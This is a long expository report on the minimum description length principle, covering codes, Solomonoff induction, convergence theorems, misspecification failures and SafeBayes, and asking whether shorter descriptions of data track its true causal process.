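# Minimum description length as a guide to true causal structure and as a training objective for AI

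## What does it mean to say that learning is compression?

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a rule for choosing between explanations of the same data. For each explanation, one adds the number of bits needed to write down the explanation to the number needed to write down the data in full with its help, then chooses the explanation with the smallest total. The Finnish information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed the rule in 1978. Statisticians have since used it mostly for model selection, such as deciding how many terms a fitted curve should have. Some researchers go further and hold that learning is compression, and that a learner who compresses the data well enough will find the process that generated the data.

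Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* explains the link between learning and compression with three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats the block 0001 throughout, and a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can reproduce it. The third has about four 0s for every 1. It also looks random, but a code that exploits the imbalance can write it in about 7,200 bits. Any regularity in a string can be used to shorten it, and shortening a string substantially requires finding a regularity. So if learning from data means finding its regularities, the amount of compression measures the amount learned, though the argument so far does not address truth or causes.

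### Probability as code length

Suppose a sender encodes each letter of a message as a string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword. The receiver can tell where one codeword stops and the next starts if no codeword is the beginning of another, as in the code a = 0, b = 10, c = 11. This condition limits the number of short codewords. Once a has the codeword 0, no other codeword can start with 0, which rules out half of the possible strings. A codeword of two digits uses up a quarter of them, one of ten digits uses up 1/1,024, and one of L digits uses up 2^−L. These shares cannot add up to more than 1, a rule known as the Kraft inequality.

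Probabilities obey the same restriction, so we can treat codes and probability distributions as two notations for the same thing. A codeword of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−L, and an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. Heads on a fair coin takes 1 bit, a particular card from a full pack takes 5.7, and an event that the code's designer thought 99% certain takes about 0.015. An encoded message must contain a whole number of bits, but a long message can be rounded up just once, at the end, which adds at most one bit to the total.

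Most data do not compress at all. Grünwald shows by counting codewords that, for any code fixed beforehand, fewer than one in a million strings of a given length will shrink by more than 20 bits. Sender and receiver have to agree on the code before the data arrive, because after seeing a string one can always design a code that gives it the codeword 1, which proves nothing about the string.

If outcomes occur with probabilities P, the best code for the sender and receiver to agree on has lengths −log₂ P. Its average length is the entropy of P, and no other code has a shorter average. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) sets out the standard result that if the sender uses a code based on another distribution Q, the average message grows by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, which measures how far the assumed probabilities are from the actual ones. For example, a coin that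 lands heads 70% of the time has an entropy of 0.881 bits per flip. Someone who assumes the coin is fair uses one bit per flip, about 119 bits more than necessary in every 1,000 flips. The average number of bits per symbol that a model needs is its cross-entropy loss, which is also the usual training objective of language models, so better prediction literally means a shorter code.

Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and cuts it into pieces, one for each possible next symbol, each as wide as that symbol's predicted probability. It keeps the piece for the symbol that comes next, cuts that piece up by the predictor's new probabilities, and repeats this until the message ends. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, work through the four letters AIXI. A has a probability of 0.45, so the interval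 shrinks to [0, 0.45). The letter I narrows it to [0.09, 0.36), and the last two letters narrow it further. The coder then extends a binary fraction digit by digit until every number that begins with those digits lies inside the final interval. For AIXI the result is 0101010, seven bits. The width w of the final interval is the product of all the predicted probabilities, and the ideal length of the compressed message is −log₂ w bits. Arithmetic coding exceeds this by no more than about two bits, however long the message is. To decode, the receiver runs the same predictor, finds the piece that contains the fraction, reads off its letter and repeats the step inside that piece.

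*Arithmetic coding for data compression* stresses the advantage of cleanly separating the model from the encoding, which lets one switch to a better predictor without changing the coder. However, the encoder and decoder must compute exactly the same probabilities. Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, point out that graphics processors can round the same sums differently on different machines. A single wrongly decoded symbol then changes the context for every later one, and the rest of the message is lost.

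### The two-part code

So far the receiver already has the predictor. In practice a sender fits a model to the data, and the receiver has neither. The honest thing is to count the model as part of the message. A two-part code first states a model M, at a cost of L(M) bits, and then states the data D with the model's help, at a cost of L(D|M) bits. The oldest form of MDL picks the model that minimises the sum

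L(M) + L(D|M).

A sender has to transmit the results of 1,000 coin flips, 700 of them heads, to a receiver. If both treat the coin as fair, each flip takes one bit, for a total of 1,000 bits, and there is no parameter to send. If the sender instead states a bias of 0.7, each head takes 0.515 bits and each tail 1.737, so the data take about 881 bits. The sender must also transmit the bias itself. Stating the observed frequency exactly would take about 10 bits, because there are 1,001 possible head counts, but that much precision is unnecessary. Choosing from a grid of 32 possible biases takes only 5 bits, and rounding to the nearest one lengthens the description of the data by less than one bit. The total for the biased coin is then about 886 bits, 114 fewer than for the fair coin.

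With 520 heads, the fair coin gives the shorter total description instead. The best-fitting bias is now 0.52, which encodes the data in about 999 bits. The best-fitting bias always fits better than the fair coin, but here it saves only one bit on the data and takes five bits to state, for a total of about 1,004 bits against the fair coin's 1,000. The two totals are equal near 542 heads. At the extreme, a "model" that lists the outcome of every flip leaves no data to encode but takes 1,000 bits itself, so it is no shorter than the fair coin's description.

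Grünwald derives a general pattern for models with k adjustable parameters and n data points: describing the parameters takes about (k/2) log₂ n bits plus a small constant. This number grows with the logarithm of the sample size, while the saving from a real regularity grows in proportion to the sample size. If 52% of 10,000 flips come up heads, stating the bias takes only 6.6 bits and saves 11.5, so the biased-coin model gives the shorter total description. The preference for the fair coin at 1,000 flips therefore meant that the data could not yet support a claim of bias, not that the coin was fair.

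The same arithmetic applies to more complex models. A polynomial with n coefficients can pass exactly through any n points with distinct x-values, but it fits the noise too and typically predicts the next point very badly. Statisticians call this overfitting. In a two-part code, each extra coefficient has to save at least as many bits in the list of deviations from the curve as it takes to write down. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), a survey of the field, presents this trade-off as a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two adequate explanations.

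L(M) is a weak spot. The only sensible choice for the data term is −log₂ of the data's probability under the model, but there is no such guidance for the model term. Grünwald complains that a hypothesis may be very long under one code for hypotheses and quite short under another, so the method is in danger of becoming arbitrary. Two-part codes are also slightly wasteful. The same 1,000 flips can be described with a stated bias of 0.70, 0.67 or 0.5, and the code reserves a codeword for every combination of bias and flips, although the sender will only ever use the shortest one for a given sequence.

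### One-part codes

Rissanen and others answered these difficulties with codes that describe the data in one piece. Each code is designed for a whole family of distributions, such as all possible biases of a coin, and describes the data almost as briefly as the family's best member, which can be identified only in hindsight. Information theorists call the extra length the regret.

The Bayesian mixture removes the waste in the two-part code. It assigns the data a weighted average of the probabilities under each member of the family, though someone still has to choose the weights. This average is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them. The resulting code is therefore never longer than the two-part code with the same weights, and is usually a little shorter.

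Normalised maximum likelihood (NML) removes that choice where it applies. It takes the probability of each possible data set under the member of the family that fits it best. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so NML divides each by their sum. The logarithm of the sum is the penalty for the model's complexity, and it is the same for every data set. No other code has a smaller worst-case regret. For 1,000 coin flips the sum is about 40 and the penalty is 5.3 bits. Grünwald interprets the penalty as roughly the logarithm of the number of distributions in the family that a sample of this size can tell apart, so 1,000 flips can distinguish about 40 coins with different biases.

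Unlike a count of parameters, this penalty measures flexibility. Grünwald reports a simulation by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt with two laws from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on stimulus. Both laws have two parameters. When samples of four points were drawn from Fechner's law, Stevens's law fitted them better in 67% of the trials, because its curve can take more shapes. Cueva found the same problem in economics with two two-parameter theories of choice under risk, expected utility and the more flexible dual theory. When expected utility had generated the data, the common criteria AIC and BIC, which penalise only the number of parameters, picked it in 48% of 10,000 simulated experiments. Cross-validation, which tests each model on data held back from the fit, picked it in 68%, and NML in 99%. When dual theory had generated the data, every criterion did well. In these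 simulations one of the two candidates was always the true one, which real data do not guarantee.

NML can't be used directly for many common model families, even the normal distribution with an unknown mean, because its normalizing sum is infinite. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes the modern remedy, which is to weight the parameters so that the sum is finite. This works, but it requires choosing the weights, and NML had seemed to remove the need for such a choice.

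The prequential code predicts each item from the earlier ones and updates the model as it goes, so it never encodes a parameter separately. For the coin, we can set the chance of heads after m flips with h heads to (h + ½)/(m + 1). The first flip then takes exactly one bit. If it was a head, the chance of another rises to 3/4, and a second head takes 0.415 bits. Early flips need extra bits because the predictor has little data, and these replace the bits that would have encoded the parameter. Grünwald and Roos note that this rule gives exactly the same code as a Bayesian mixture with Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice of weights.

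| Code | 700 heads in 1,000 | 520 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Two-part, bias stated in 5 bits | 886.3 | 1,003.9 |
| Bayesian mixture, equal weights | 886.1 | 1,003.5 |
| Normalised maximum likelihood | 886.6 | 1,004.2 |
| Prequential | 886.6 | 1,004.2 |

The choice between these codes hardly matters for a coin, but it matters very much for a neural network, because a two-part code would have to state every weight to some precision, and there is no obvious way to choose that precision. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) describes how the prequential code avoids this problem. Alice wants to send Bob the labels of a set of images that both of them have. They agree in advance on the network's architecture, its initial weights and the training procedure. Alice encodes a first block of labels with the untrained network,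 and Bob decodes them. Both then train their copies of the network on that block, and Alice encodes the next block with the improved network. At the end Bob has all the labels and, after one last round of training, the trained network too, although every bit he received encoded a label. The regret takes the place of L(M) in this code, and it is smaller when the network learns quickly from few examples.

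### The shortest program

The codes above all work within a chosen family of models. Allowing any computer program as a description removes that restriction. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts on a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. The first million digits of π have low complexity because a short program computes them, while a million fair coin flips almost certainly have complexity of about a million bits.

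This seems to depend on the programming language, and the invariance theorem limits by how much. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

This is because one can write an interpreter for B in A and put it in front of any program in B. The result is a program in A that is longer by the length of the interpreter. This constant does not depend on x, so it is negligible for very long strings, but not for short ones. The decision about the 520 heads depended on a difference of four bits, and an interpreter is much longer than that. Grünwald gives this as one of two reasons why the ideal form of MDL cannot be applied in practice. The other is that no algorithm can compute K(x) for every x.

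From program length one also gets a way to weigh hypotheses. Solomonoff's universal prior gives a hypothesis whose program is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so that each extra bit halves the weight and a program ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. As hypotheses one takes all programs q that assign probabilities to data. The prediction is then a Bayesian mixture over everything computable, S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) q(x). Delétang and colleagues draw out what follows, again from the fact that a sum is at least as large as each of its terms:

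−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q).

If some 500-bit program describes the source of the data, the mixture needs at most 500 bits more than that program would to encode the data, however long the data are. The prior also explains why two-part MDL so closely resembles Bayesian inference. Minimising L(M) + L(D|M) is the same as maximising the prior weight, 2^−L(M), times the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under M.

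The ideal version came first. Ray Solomonoff published his theory of inductive inference in 1964, and Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently reached the same notion of complexity within a few years. In 1968 Chris Wallace and David Boulton, who did not know of Kolmogorov's work, introduced what became the minimum message length principle, a close relative of MDL that relies openly on Bayesian priors. *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (Rissanen, 1978) applied the idea to time series. Minimising the number of digits needed to write the series down gives estimates of both the number of parameters the model should have and their values. The one-part codes entered MDL later, with the prequential code in 1984, the mixture code in 1987 and NML in 1996. In *Stochastic Complexity and Modeling*, Rissanen also proved a lower bound on code length that is also a lower bound on prediction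 error.

### The process behind the data

The data-generating process is whatever in the world produced the data, including its mechanisms and its randomness. For the coin, it is the metal, the hand and the table; for a weather record, it is the atmosphere, the instruments and the people who read them. A causal graph is a diagram of such a process in which an arrow from X to Y means that changing X would change Y. In a graph of the weather, arrows run from air pressure to the barometer and from air pressure to storms, but none runs from the barometer to storms. An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms alone, as when someone pushes the barometer's needle down. A low reading is normally good evidence of a coming storm, but one produced by pushing the needle is not, and the push doesn't change the weather. Given a column of barometer readings, a record of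 storms takes fewer bits to write down, because the readings help predict storms even though the barometer doesn't cause them.

Compression's connection to prediction is much easier to explain than its connection to the process that generated the data. Rissanen rejected the second connection. He regarded models as languages for describing useful properties of data and thought it a mistake to assume that a true distribution had generated them. Grünwald is milder, but he also treats the preference for simple models as a strategy for small samples and denies that it expresses a belief that simple models are more likely to be true. Li and Vitanyi (1997) claim a stronger connection, arguing that, as samples grow, maximal compression identifies good hypotheses except in cases whose total probability shrinks to zero. When the data are text, it is also unclear whether a learner would be approaching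 the world or the habits of the people who write about it. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) takes the second view, that "models compress text, not reality".

This report tests the strong claim that as a learner approaches the shortest total description of the data, its model approaches the process that generated the data, including which variables cause which. Anyone who wants to train AI systems on description length for this reason needs the claim to be true and a training procedure that can get near the shortest description.

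## Does the shortest description converge on the process that produced the data?

If a learner's hypotheses include the true process, its predictions converge on the true probabilities, and in some cases their total error has a known limit. The theorems that prove this are about predictions, and a learner can predict correctly with the wrong mechanism. If none of the hypotheses is true, the one with the shortest total description can remain worse than the best one, no matter how much data the learner sees.

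### Solomonoff's bound

Suppose a computable process μ generates an endless string of bits, possibly with some randomness, and gives each finite string x a probability μ(x). In Solomonoff's mixture, here called M, this process has a weight of 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities. The mixture is at least as large as this one term, so for every string x

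M(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) μ(x).

This is the dominance inequality. Solomonoff derived a limit on prediction error from it in 1978, and Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, give a proof that takes only a few lines. Rearranging and taking natural logarithms gives

ln [μ(x) / M(x)] ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, given what came before. The logarithm on the left is therefore a sum with one term per bit. Averaged over the strings that μ generates, each term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of M's prediction from the true one, which is never negative. So all these divergences together cannot exceed K(μ) ln 2, however long the string becomes. The divergence between two predictions is also at least as large as the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities. Hence

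Σ_t E Σ_a [μ(a | past) − M(a | past)]² ≤ K(μ) ln 2,

where t runs over all time steps, a over the possible next symbols, and E is the average over the histories that μ generates.

For a process with a 100-bit program, the right-hand side is 100 × 0.693, or 69.3. If M's probability for a 1 is off by d, so is its probability for a 0, and the step adds 2d² to the total. On average, M can therefore be off by 0.1 or more on at most 3,466 of the infinitely many steps. For errors of 0.01 or more, the limit is about 347,000.

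The bound does not restrict when these errors occur. A process that follows one rule for a million bits and then switches to another may need only a slightly longer program than one that never switches, and M will make new errors after the switch. The bound also depends on the programming language, because K does. In a language that needs a 10,000-bit interpreter to run the 100-bit program, the limit rises from 69.3 to about 7,000.

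*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that the result holds for any computable environment, because M's list contains all of them. Computability is a weak assumption, but no computer can calculate M exactly.

### Two-part codes

Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved a similar result in 1991 for a learner that keeps only one hypothesis, the one with the smallest L(M) + L(D|M). They assumed that the data points are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If that distribution is on the learner's list, the chosen hypothesis converges to it as the sample grows. The speed depends on what they called the index of resolvability,

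R_n = min over q of [ L(q)/n + D(μ‖q) ],

where n is the number of data points, L(q) the number of bits needed to state hypothesis q, and D(μ‖q) the divergence of q from the truth in bits per data point. The index is the cost per data point of the best compromise between a hypothesis that is cheap to state and one that is accurate.

Suppose the true distribution takes 100 bits to state, and a 20-bit approximation needs 0.001 extra bits to encode each data point. With 10,000 points, stating the truth adds 0.01 bits per point. The approximation adds only 0.003, of which 0.002 is for stating it and 0.001 is for its inaccuracy. The approximation gives the shorter total description until the sample reaches 80,000 points. With a million points, the truth adds 0.0001 bits per point and the approximation about ten times as much. The index thus measures how finely a sample of a given size can resolve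 the truth. It also applies when the list contains only approximations that get closer and closer to the truth.

According to Poland and Hutter's summary, the index limits both the excess code length and the distance between the predicted and the true distribution. On the limit on distance, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) point out in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that Barron and Cover's general theorems hold if each bit of L(D|M) counts for slightly less than one bit, and that the ordinary sum requires additional assumptions. *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy* has an example in which the index is only ln 4/n, yet ordinary two-part MDL does not converge at a matching rate.

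Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, observe that if the truth is on a countable list, then under very weak conditions MDL will eventually converge on it whatever code it uses for the hypotheses, provided that the codewords do not change with the sample size. A code that gave the truth a very long codeword would only delay this. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on the truth being simple, and it doesn't show whether simplicity is evidence of truth.

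### The price of choosing a single model

Poland and Hutter dropped the assumption that observations are independent, which fails for successive words in a text or successive days of weather. They required only that the true distribution be on a countable list, and proved that the predictions of two-part MDL still converge to the true probabilities with probability one. But the bound on the total squared error is exponentially larger than the mixture's. If the truth has weight w, the bound is ln(1/w) for the mixture and 1/w + ln(1/w) for MDL. For the 100-bit process, it rises from 69.3 to about 1.3 × 10^30.

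One of their examples shows how this happens. It has 1,024 hypotheses, each with a 10-bit codeword. The true one always predicts 1s. Each of the others predicts 1s before a different position, from 1 to 1,023, and 0s from that position on. The data are all 1s, so at each of the first 1,023 steps, exactly one of the remaining hypotheses predicts a 0. An MDL predictor can compare the shortest description of the data followed by a 0 with the shortest description of the data followed by a 1. Both take 10 bits, so it gives each continuation a probability of one half at each of these steps, and its total squared error is about 512. A learner that adopts one of the tied hypotheses could do even worse, because with unlucky tie-breaking it would be wrong at all 1,023 steps.

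The mixture gives each outcome a probability equal to the share of remaining hypotheses that predict it. At the first step, the probability of a 0 is 1/1,024, and it rises to one half only at step 1,023, when two hypotheses are left. The mixture's total squared error is about 1.3, well below the limit of ln 1,024, or about 6.9.

The mixture can be badly wrong only if hypotheses with a large share of its weight are wrong together, and the next observation is then evidence against all of them. Each such error can remove half the remaining weight, so about 100 errors are enough to find a hypothesis with a weight of 2^−100. A learner that uses a single hypothesis can be badly wrong whenever that hypothesis is, and the error may give no evidence against the other hypotheses, of which 2^100 can have codewords as short as the true one's.

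The worst case is milder for independent data. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* proves that the exponential gap can still occur when every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias. But in the coin example that Poland and Hutter discuss, the error falls in proportion to 1/n for a very long time, which they consider tolerable in practice. These results matter for machine learning because most of it predicts with a single model. Training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting and then predicting with that network alone is an approximate form of two-part MDL, according to Poland and Hutter.

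### Right predictions from the wrong mechanism

A learner's predictions can converge on the correct ones even if it never selects the true hypothesis. Poland and Hutter give an example with two hypotheses. The true one has a weight of 1/8 and predicts only 0s. The false one gives a 1 a probability of 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on. If the false hypothesis has the remaining weight of 7/8, it takes 0.2 bits to state and 1.8 bits to encode an endless run of 0s, for a total of about 2. The true hypothesis takes 3 bits to state and none to encode the data. MDL therefore always selects the false hypothesis, even though by the tenth step it gives a 1 a probability of less than one in a thousand.

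The two hypotheses in this example become more and more alike. Barron proved that MDL eventually settles on the true distribution if an endless sequence of data would distinguish any two hypotheses with certainty. Coins with different fixed biases meet this condition.

Even then, MDL has identified only a distribution, and many programs can compute the same one. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* mentions quicksort and bubblesort, which work differently but turn any list into the same sorted list. If the data contain only the sorted lists, both procedures encode them equally well, so MDL will decide between them by program length alone, choosing the shorter. In a probabilistic example from the discussion under the essay, hypothesis A tosses a fair coin once, at the start, and then behaves like B or like C depending on the result. A learner that gives A,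 B and C equal weight will always make the same predictions as one that considers only B and C, with equal weight.

The same problem arises with causes. One program might draw the air pressure first and then the barometer reading, another might do the reverse, and both can give every possible record the same probability. Someone who could predict the record perfectly still couldn't tell from those predictions which causal direction is right, though the programs' lengths might suggest one. Solomonoff's bound is also an average over the histories that μ generates by itself. If nobody moves the barometer's needle by hand in those histories, the bound doesn't guarantee that M will predict well after someone does.

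The *Technical Introduction* notes that an observer sees only a small part of the universe, so the hypothesis has to reproduce that observer's data. It must describe both the universe and the observer's place in it.

### When no hypothesis is true

In practice, the process that produced the data is usually not among the hypotheses, which statisticians call misspecification. A statistician who fits a straight line with constant noise rarely believes that the world works that way, but hopes to find the best line. Grünwald and Langford proved, in a result first published in 2004, that in this situation both MDL and Bayesian inference can fail to find the best hypothesis even with unlimited data.

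Their learner has to predict labels that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each example has an infinite list of binary features, and each feature has a classifier that repeats its value. One classifier is good and errs on 20% of examples. The rest are bad, and we can set their error rate at 35% by making 70% of the examples "hard" and 30% "easy". Each bad classifier guesses at random on the hard examples, independently of the others, and is always right on the easy ones.

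The two-part code first names a classifier and then lists the examples it gets wrong. With 10,000 examples, listing the good classifier's errors takes about 7,200 bits. There are infinitely many bad classifiers, and one of the first 2^7,000 or so probably matches all 7,000 hard labels by chance. Naming that classifier takes about 7,000 bits, and it has no errors to list.

| Classifier | Bits to name it | Bits for the labels | Total | Errors on new examples |
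|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | a few | about 7,200 | about 7,200 | 20% |
| Lucky | about 7,000 | 0 | about 7,000 | 35% |

MDL picks the lucky classifier. More data do not help, because the difference between the totals grows with the sample. The old lucky classifier stops fitting well in a larger sample, but another one further down the list takes its place. Grünwald and Langford obtain a gap of up to 16 percentage points for MDL, with an error rate of nearly 36% where 20% was possible. For full Bayesian prediction, which averages over all the classifiers, they prove a smaller gap of about 6 points and suspect that the true gap is as large as MDL's.

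This cannot go on indefinitely when the truth is on the list. The probability that a given rival encodes the data in k fewer bits than the truth is at most 2^−k. Finding such a lucky rival would mean searching through about 2^k of them, and naming it would take about k bits, which cancels the saving. In Grünwald and Langford's problem, the truth is not on the list, and the good classifier is only the best one there. The code treats that classifier's errors as equally likely on every example, but on easy examples all the bad classifiers agree, and their agreement reveals the label. No hypothesis on the list can express this rule, so the good classifier needs more bits than the truth would, and a rival can by luck encode the data in fewer bits than the good classifier does.

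The proof requires a code whose codewords lengthen slowly along the list of hypotheses, as in Rissanen's standard code for the integers. If the codewords lengthen several times as fast, the gap shrinks but does not always close. The problem persists even when Grünwald and Langford make the best hypothesis's divergence from the truth as small as they like. If the list were finite, enough data would remove the problem. They concede that this exact problem is unlikely to arise in practice, but argue that related ones may.

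Adding all mixtures of the hypotheses to the list may not solve the problem, and it can lead to more mistakes. Grünwald and Langford give an example with three classifiers. On each data point, one classifier, chosen at random, is right, and the other two both repeat the result of the same coin toss. Each classifier errs a third of the time, and a code based on any one of them needs 0.92 bits per label. An equal mixture of the three needs only 0.79 bits. But the classifiers disagree on half the data points, and the majority is wrong whenever they do, so the mixture errs half the time.

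A different rule, which uses description lengths but does not minimise their total, does find the good classifier. It picks the classifier with the lowest sum of observed error rate and a penalty that grows with the square root of the ratio of its codeword length to the sample size. In the example with 10,000 labels, the good classifier scores about 0.22 and the lucky one about 0.49. Grünwald and Langford prove that the error rate of the rule's choice always approaches the lowest on the list as the sample grows.

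### Lowering the learning rate

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) found the same kind of failure in ordinary regression. They toss a fair coin for each data point. If it lands heads, they draw x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to noise around zero. If it lands tails, they place the point exactly at (0, 0). The candidate models are polynomials, and their only false assumption is that the noise is equally strong everywhere. The best prediction of y is zero for every x, and the simplest model predicts exactly that.

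With 100 points and polynomials of degree up to 50, standard Bayesian inference fits a curve with spurious bends. The main experiments use many independent input variables instead of powers of x, and in them Bayesian inference puts its weight on increasingly complex models as the sample grows. The points at (0, 0) cause the trouble even though they lie exactly on the correct curve, and Bayesian inference does very well without them. Standard alternatives such as AIC, BIC and cross-validation also have serious problems on these data.

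Grünwald and van Ommen attribute the failure to what they call hypercompression, in which the Bayesian mixture encodes the data in fewer bits than the best single model on the list. A mixture of complex curves can do this because the curves nearly agree at x = 0 and spread out elsewhere. Combining them produces the effect of noise that varies with x, which none of them can represent alone. The mixture therefore compresses the data better even though its curves are worse, and the average of those curves predicts y badly.

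Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before combining it with the prior. For a two-part code this means minimising

L(M) + η L(D|M),

so that each bit saved on the data counts for only η bits. If η is 1, this is ordinary MDL, and if η is 0, the learner ignores the data. For the 10,000 labels above, η = 0.9 reduces the good classifier's total to about 6,500 bits, while the lucky one still costs about 7,000. If the bad classifiers erred on 25% of examples instead of 35%, however, a lucky one would cost only about 5,000 bits, and η would have to be below 0.7. The right value thus depends on the unknown truth.

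In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, choosing the η that gives the shortest prequential code leads to a value near 1 and does not help. Their SafeBayes algorithm uses a slightly different measure. For each outcome in order, it calculates how many bits each model would need and averages these numbers, weighted by the models' current posterior probabilities. The usual method averages the predictions first, then calculates how many bits the averaged prediction needs. The two results are close when the plausible models agree. When they disagree, the SafeBayes number is larger because it includes individual models' errors that averaging the predictions would conceal. SafeBayes tries a range of values for η and keeps the one with the smallest total. In the polynomial example it chooses about 0.4 and predicts well. Across the experiments it clearly beats standard Bayes when the model is wrong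 and is hardly worse when the model is right.

The evidence for this repair in regression is experimental, although Grünwald had earlier proved good convergence rates for SafeBayes on various other problems. He and van Ommen tested four versions, of which one was uncompetitive and none of the others was clearly best. They also leave open how often such failures occur in real data. Even when the repair works, it leads only to the best model on the list and cannot supply a mechanism that the list lacks. In their regression problem, SafeBayes gets closer to the true curve but compresses the data somewhat less. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend standard Bayes to anyone who cares only about code length, and SafeBayes to those who want accurate predictions of y or a reliable estimate of their error.

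## Why should a shorter description be closer to the truth?

No theorem shows that shorter descriptions are in general closer to the truth, and Rissanen did not think statisticians should be looking for the truth. The best-known argument for the claim assumes much of its conclusion. A more promising argument is that false rules need more and more bits to encode their exceptions, but this works only if the data contain those exceptions.

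### Models without a true distribution

Rissanen wrote in 1989, in a passage Grünwald quotes, that conclusions drawn from an assumed true distribution "may be entertaining but quite irrelevant to the task at hand". His reasons, given in *Basics of estimation* (2010), were that no finite sample can determine a distribution, so "by wanting the 'truth' we are asking too much", and that whether a true distribution exists is "neither here nor there". He also thought the assumption harmful, because it makes statisticians look for one correct model and neglect others that are nearly as good. He compared fitting a model to measuring an object with a yardstick, because the fit shows whether the data have a certain property and to what extent.

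An example in *Algorithmic Statistics and Kolmogorov's Structure Functions* supports him. A fair coin happens to land heads 100 times in a row. Describing these tosses takes only a few bits under the hypothesis "always heads", but 100 bits under the hypothesis that the coin is fair. A method that inferred a fair coin from these data would be right about the cause, but it would clearly be a bad method.

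If there is no truth to find, a short description needs no further defence, but it also doesn't help someone who wants to know what produced the data. In *Less Is More, or Ecce data!*, a review of Rissanen's 1989 book, Shalizi complains that Rissanen never shows that the shortest models also predict or explain well. Shalizi adds that the principle doesn't forbid choosing a new code for each data set to make the description of those data very short. NML partly answers this objection by fixing the code once someone has chosen a family of models, but Rissanen accepts that choosing the family takes prior knowledge.

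Grünwald defends the preference for simple models as a strategy, and writes that "a strategy cannot be true or false, it is 'clever' or 'stupid'". In his example, the data follow y = exp(x) plus noise, for x between −1 and 1, and no polynomial matches the exponential curve exactly. The best straight line misses it by up to 0.28, the best parabola by 0.045 and the best cubic by 0.0055. In a small sample, the noise hides an error of 0.045, so MDL chooses a low degree. With few candidates, a good fit is unlikely to be luck, so the parabola's error on the sample is a fair guide to its error on new data. As the sample grows, MDL chooses higher degrees, and its polynomials converge on the curve.

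Grünwald still wants MDL to find the true distribution when it is among the candidates. He treats this as a sanity check, since a method that failed in the ideal case couldn't be trusted in harder ones. But his defence is about prediction from small samples, where the parabola is a good choice even though it is the wrong law.

### A world run by a program

The opposite position assumes that a computer program generates everything we observe, and that we know nothing about the program. The *Technical Introduction* represents this ignorance by tossing a fair coin for each bit of the program and running the result on a universal machine. As in the universal prior, each extra bit in the code for a set of physical laws then halves that code's probability. Laws that many programs encode also gain probability, even if none of those programs is especially short. So a preference for simple laws seems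 to follow from the assumption that the world is computed.

However, computability only rules out some worlds and doesn't determine how probable the others are. The preference for short programs comes from assuming that coin tosses chose the bits of the world's program. If they chose the bits of the world's history instead, all histories of the same length would be equally probable and nobody could learn anything from the past. That may be a good reason to hope that the program was chosen at random, but it isn't evidence that it was. *Algorithmic information theory* lists Occam's razor among the theory's ingredients and notes that any decreasing function of Kolmogorov complexity could have served as the prior.

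The process behind a particular data set may also be much less versatile than a universal machine. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) examines such processes and finds that they can produce simple patterns with low probability. Simplicity still helps with prediction in such cases, but less. For a finite-state transducer, which has a fixed, limited memory, predictions based on simplicity were right only 63% of the time when the patterns were sampled uniformly.

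A better argument relies on Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which holds even if the world's program wasn't chosen at random. Sterkenburg (2016) reconstructs this argument in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictors favour sequences with short descriptions and are reliable in essentially every case, so a preference for simplicity leads to reliable predictions.

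Sterkenburg's objection rests on a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter. A hypothesis is effective if a computer can approximate its probabilities ever more closely from below. The theorem shows that the predictors defined by running random programs on universal machines are exactly the Bayesian mixtures over all effective hypotheses with effective weights. One can therefore restate the argument, without mentioning simplicity, as the claim that predictors that assume an effective process are reliable if the process is effective. Sterkenburg concludes that the argument's result was already contained in its assumptions.

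The objection succeeds against this argument. The mixture converges because it gives the truth some positive weight, as the dominance inequality showed, and a prior that favoured 1,000-bit programs over 100-bit ones would do that too. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) adds that the class of predictors obtained over all universal machines is the same if the program's bits come from a biased coin instead of a fair one. A biased coin can make a longer code far more probable than a shorter one. If it gives a 1 on 90% of tosses, a code of twenty 1s has a probability of about 12%, while a code of six 0s has a probability of one in a million.

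Any prior over infinitely many programs must favour short ones in a weak sense. Only finitely many programs have any given length, and the weights of all programs cannot add up to more than 1, so the weights must become very small once programs are long enough. But "long enough" could mean a billion bits, so this is no reason to prefer a 100-bit program to a 1,000-bit one.

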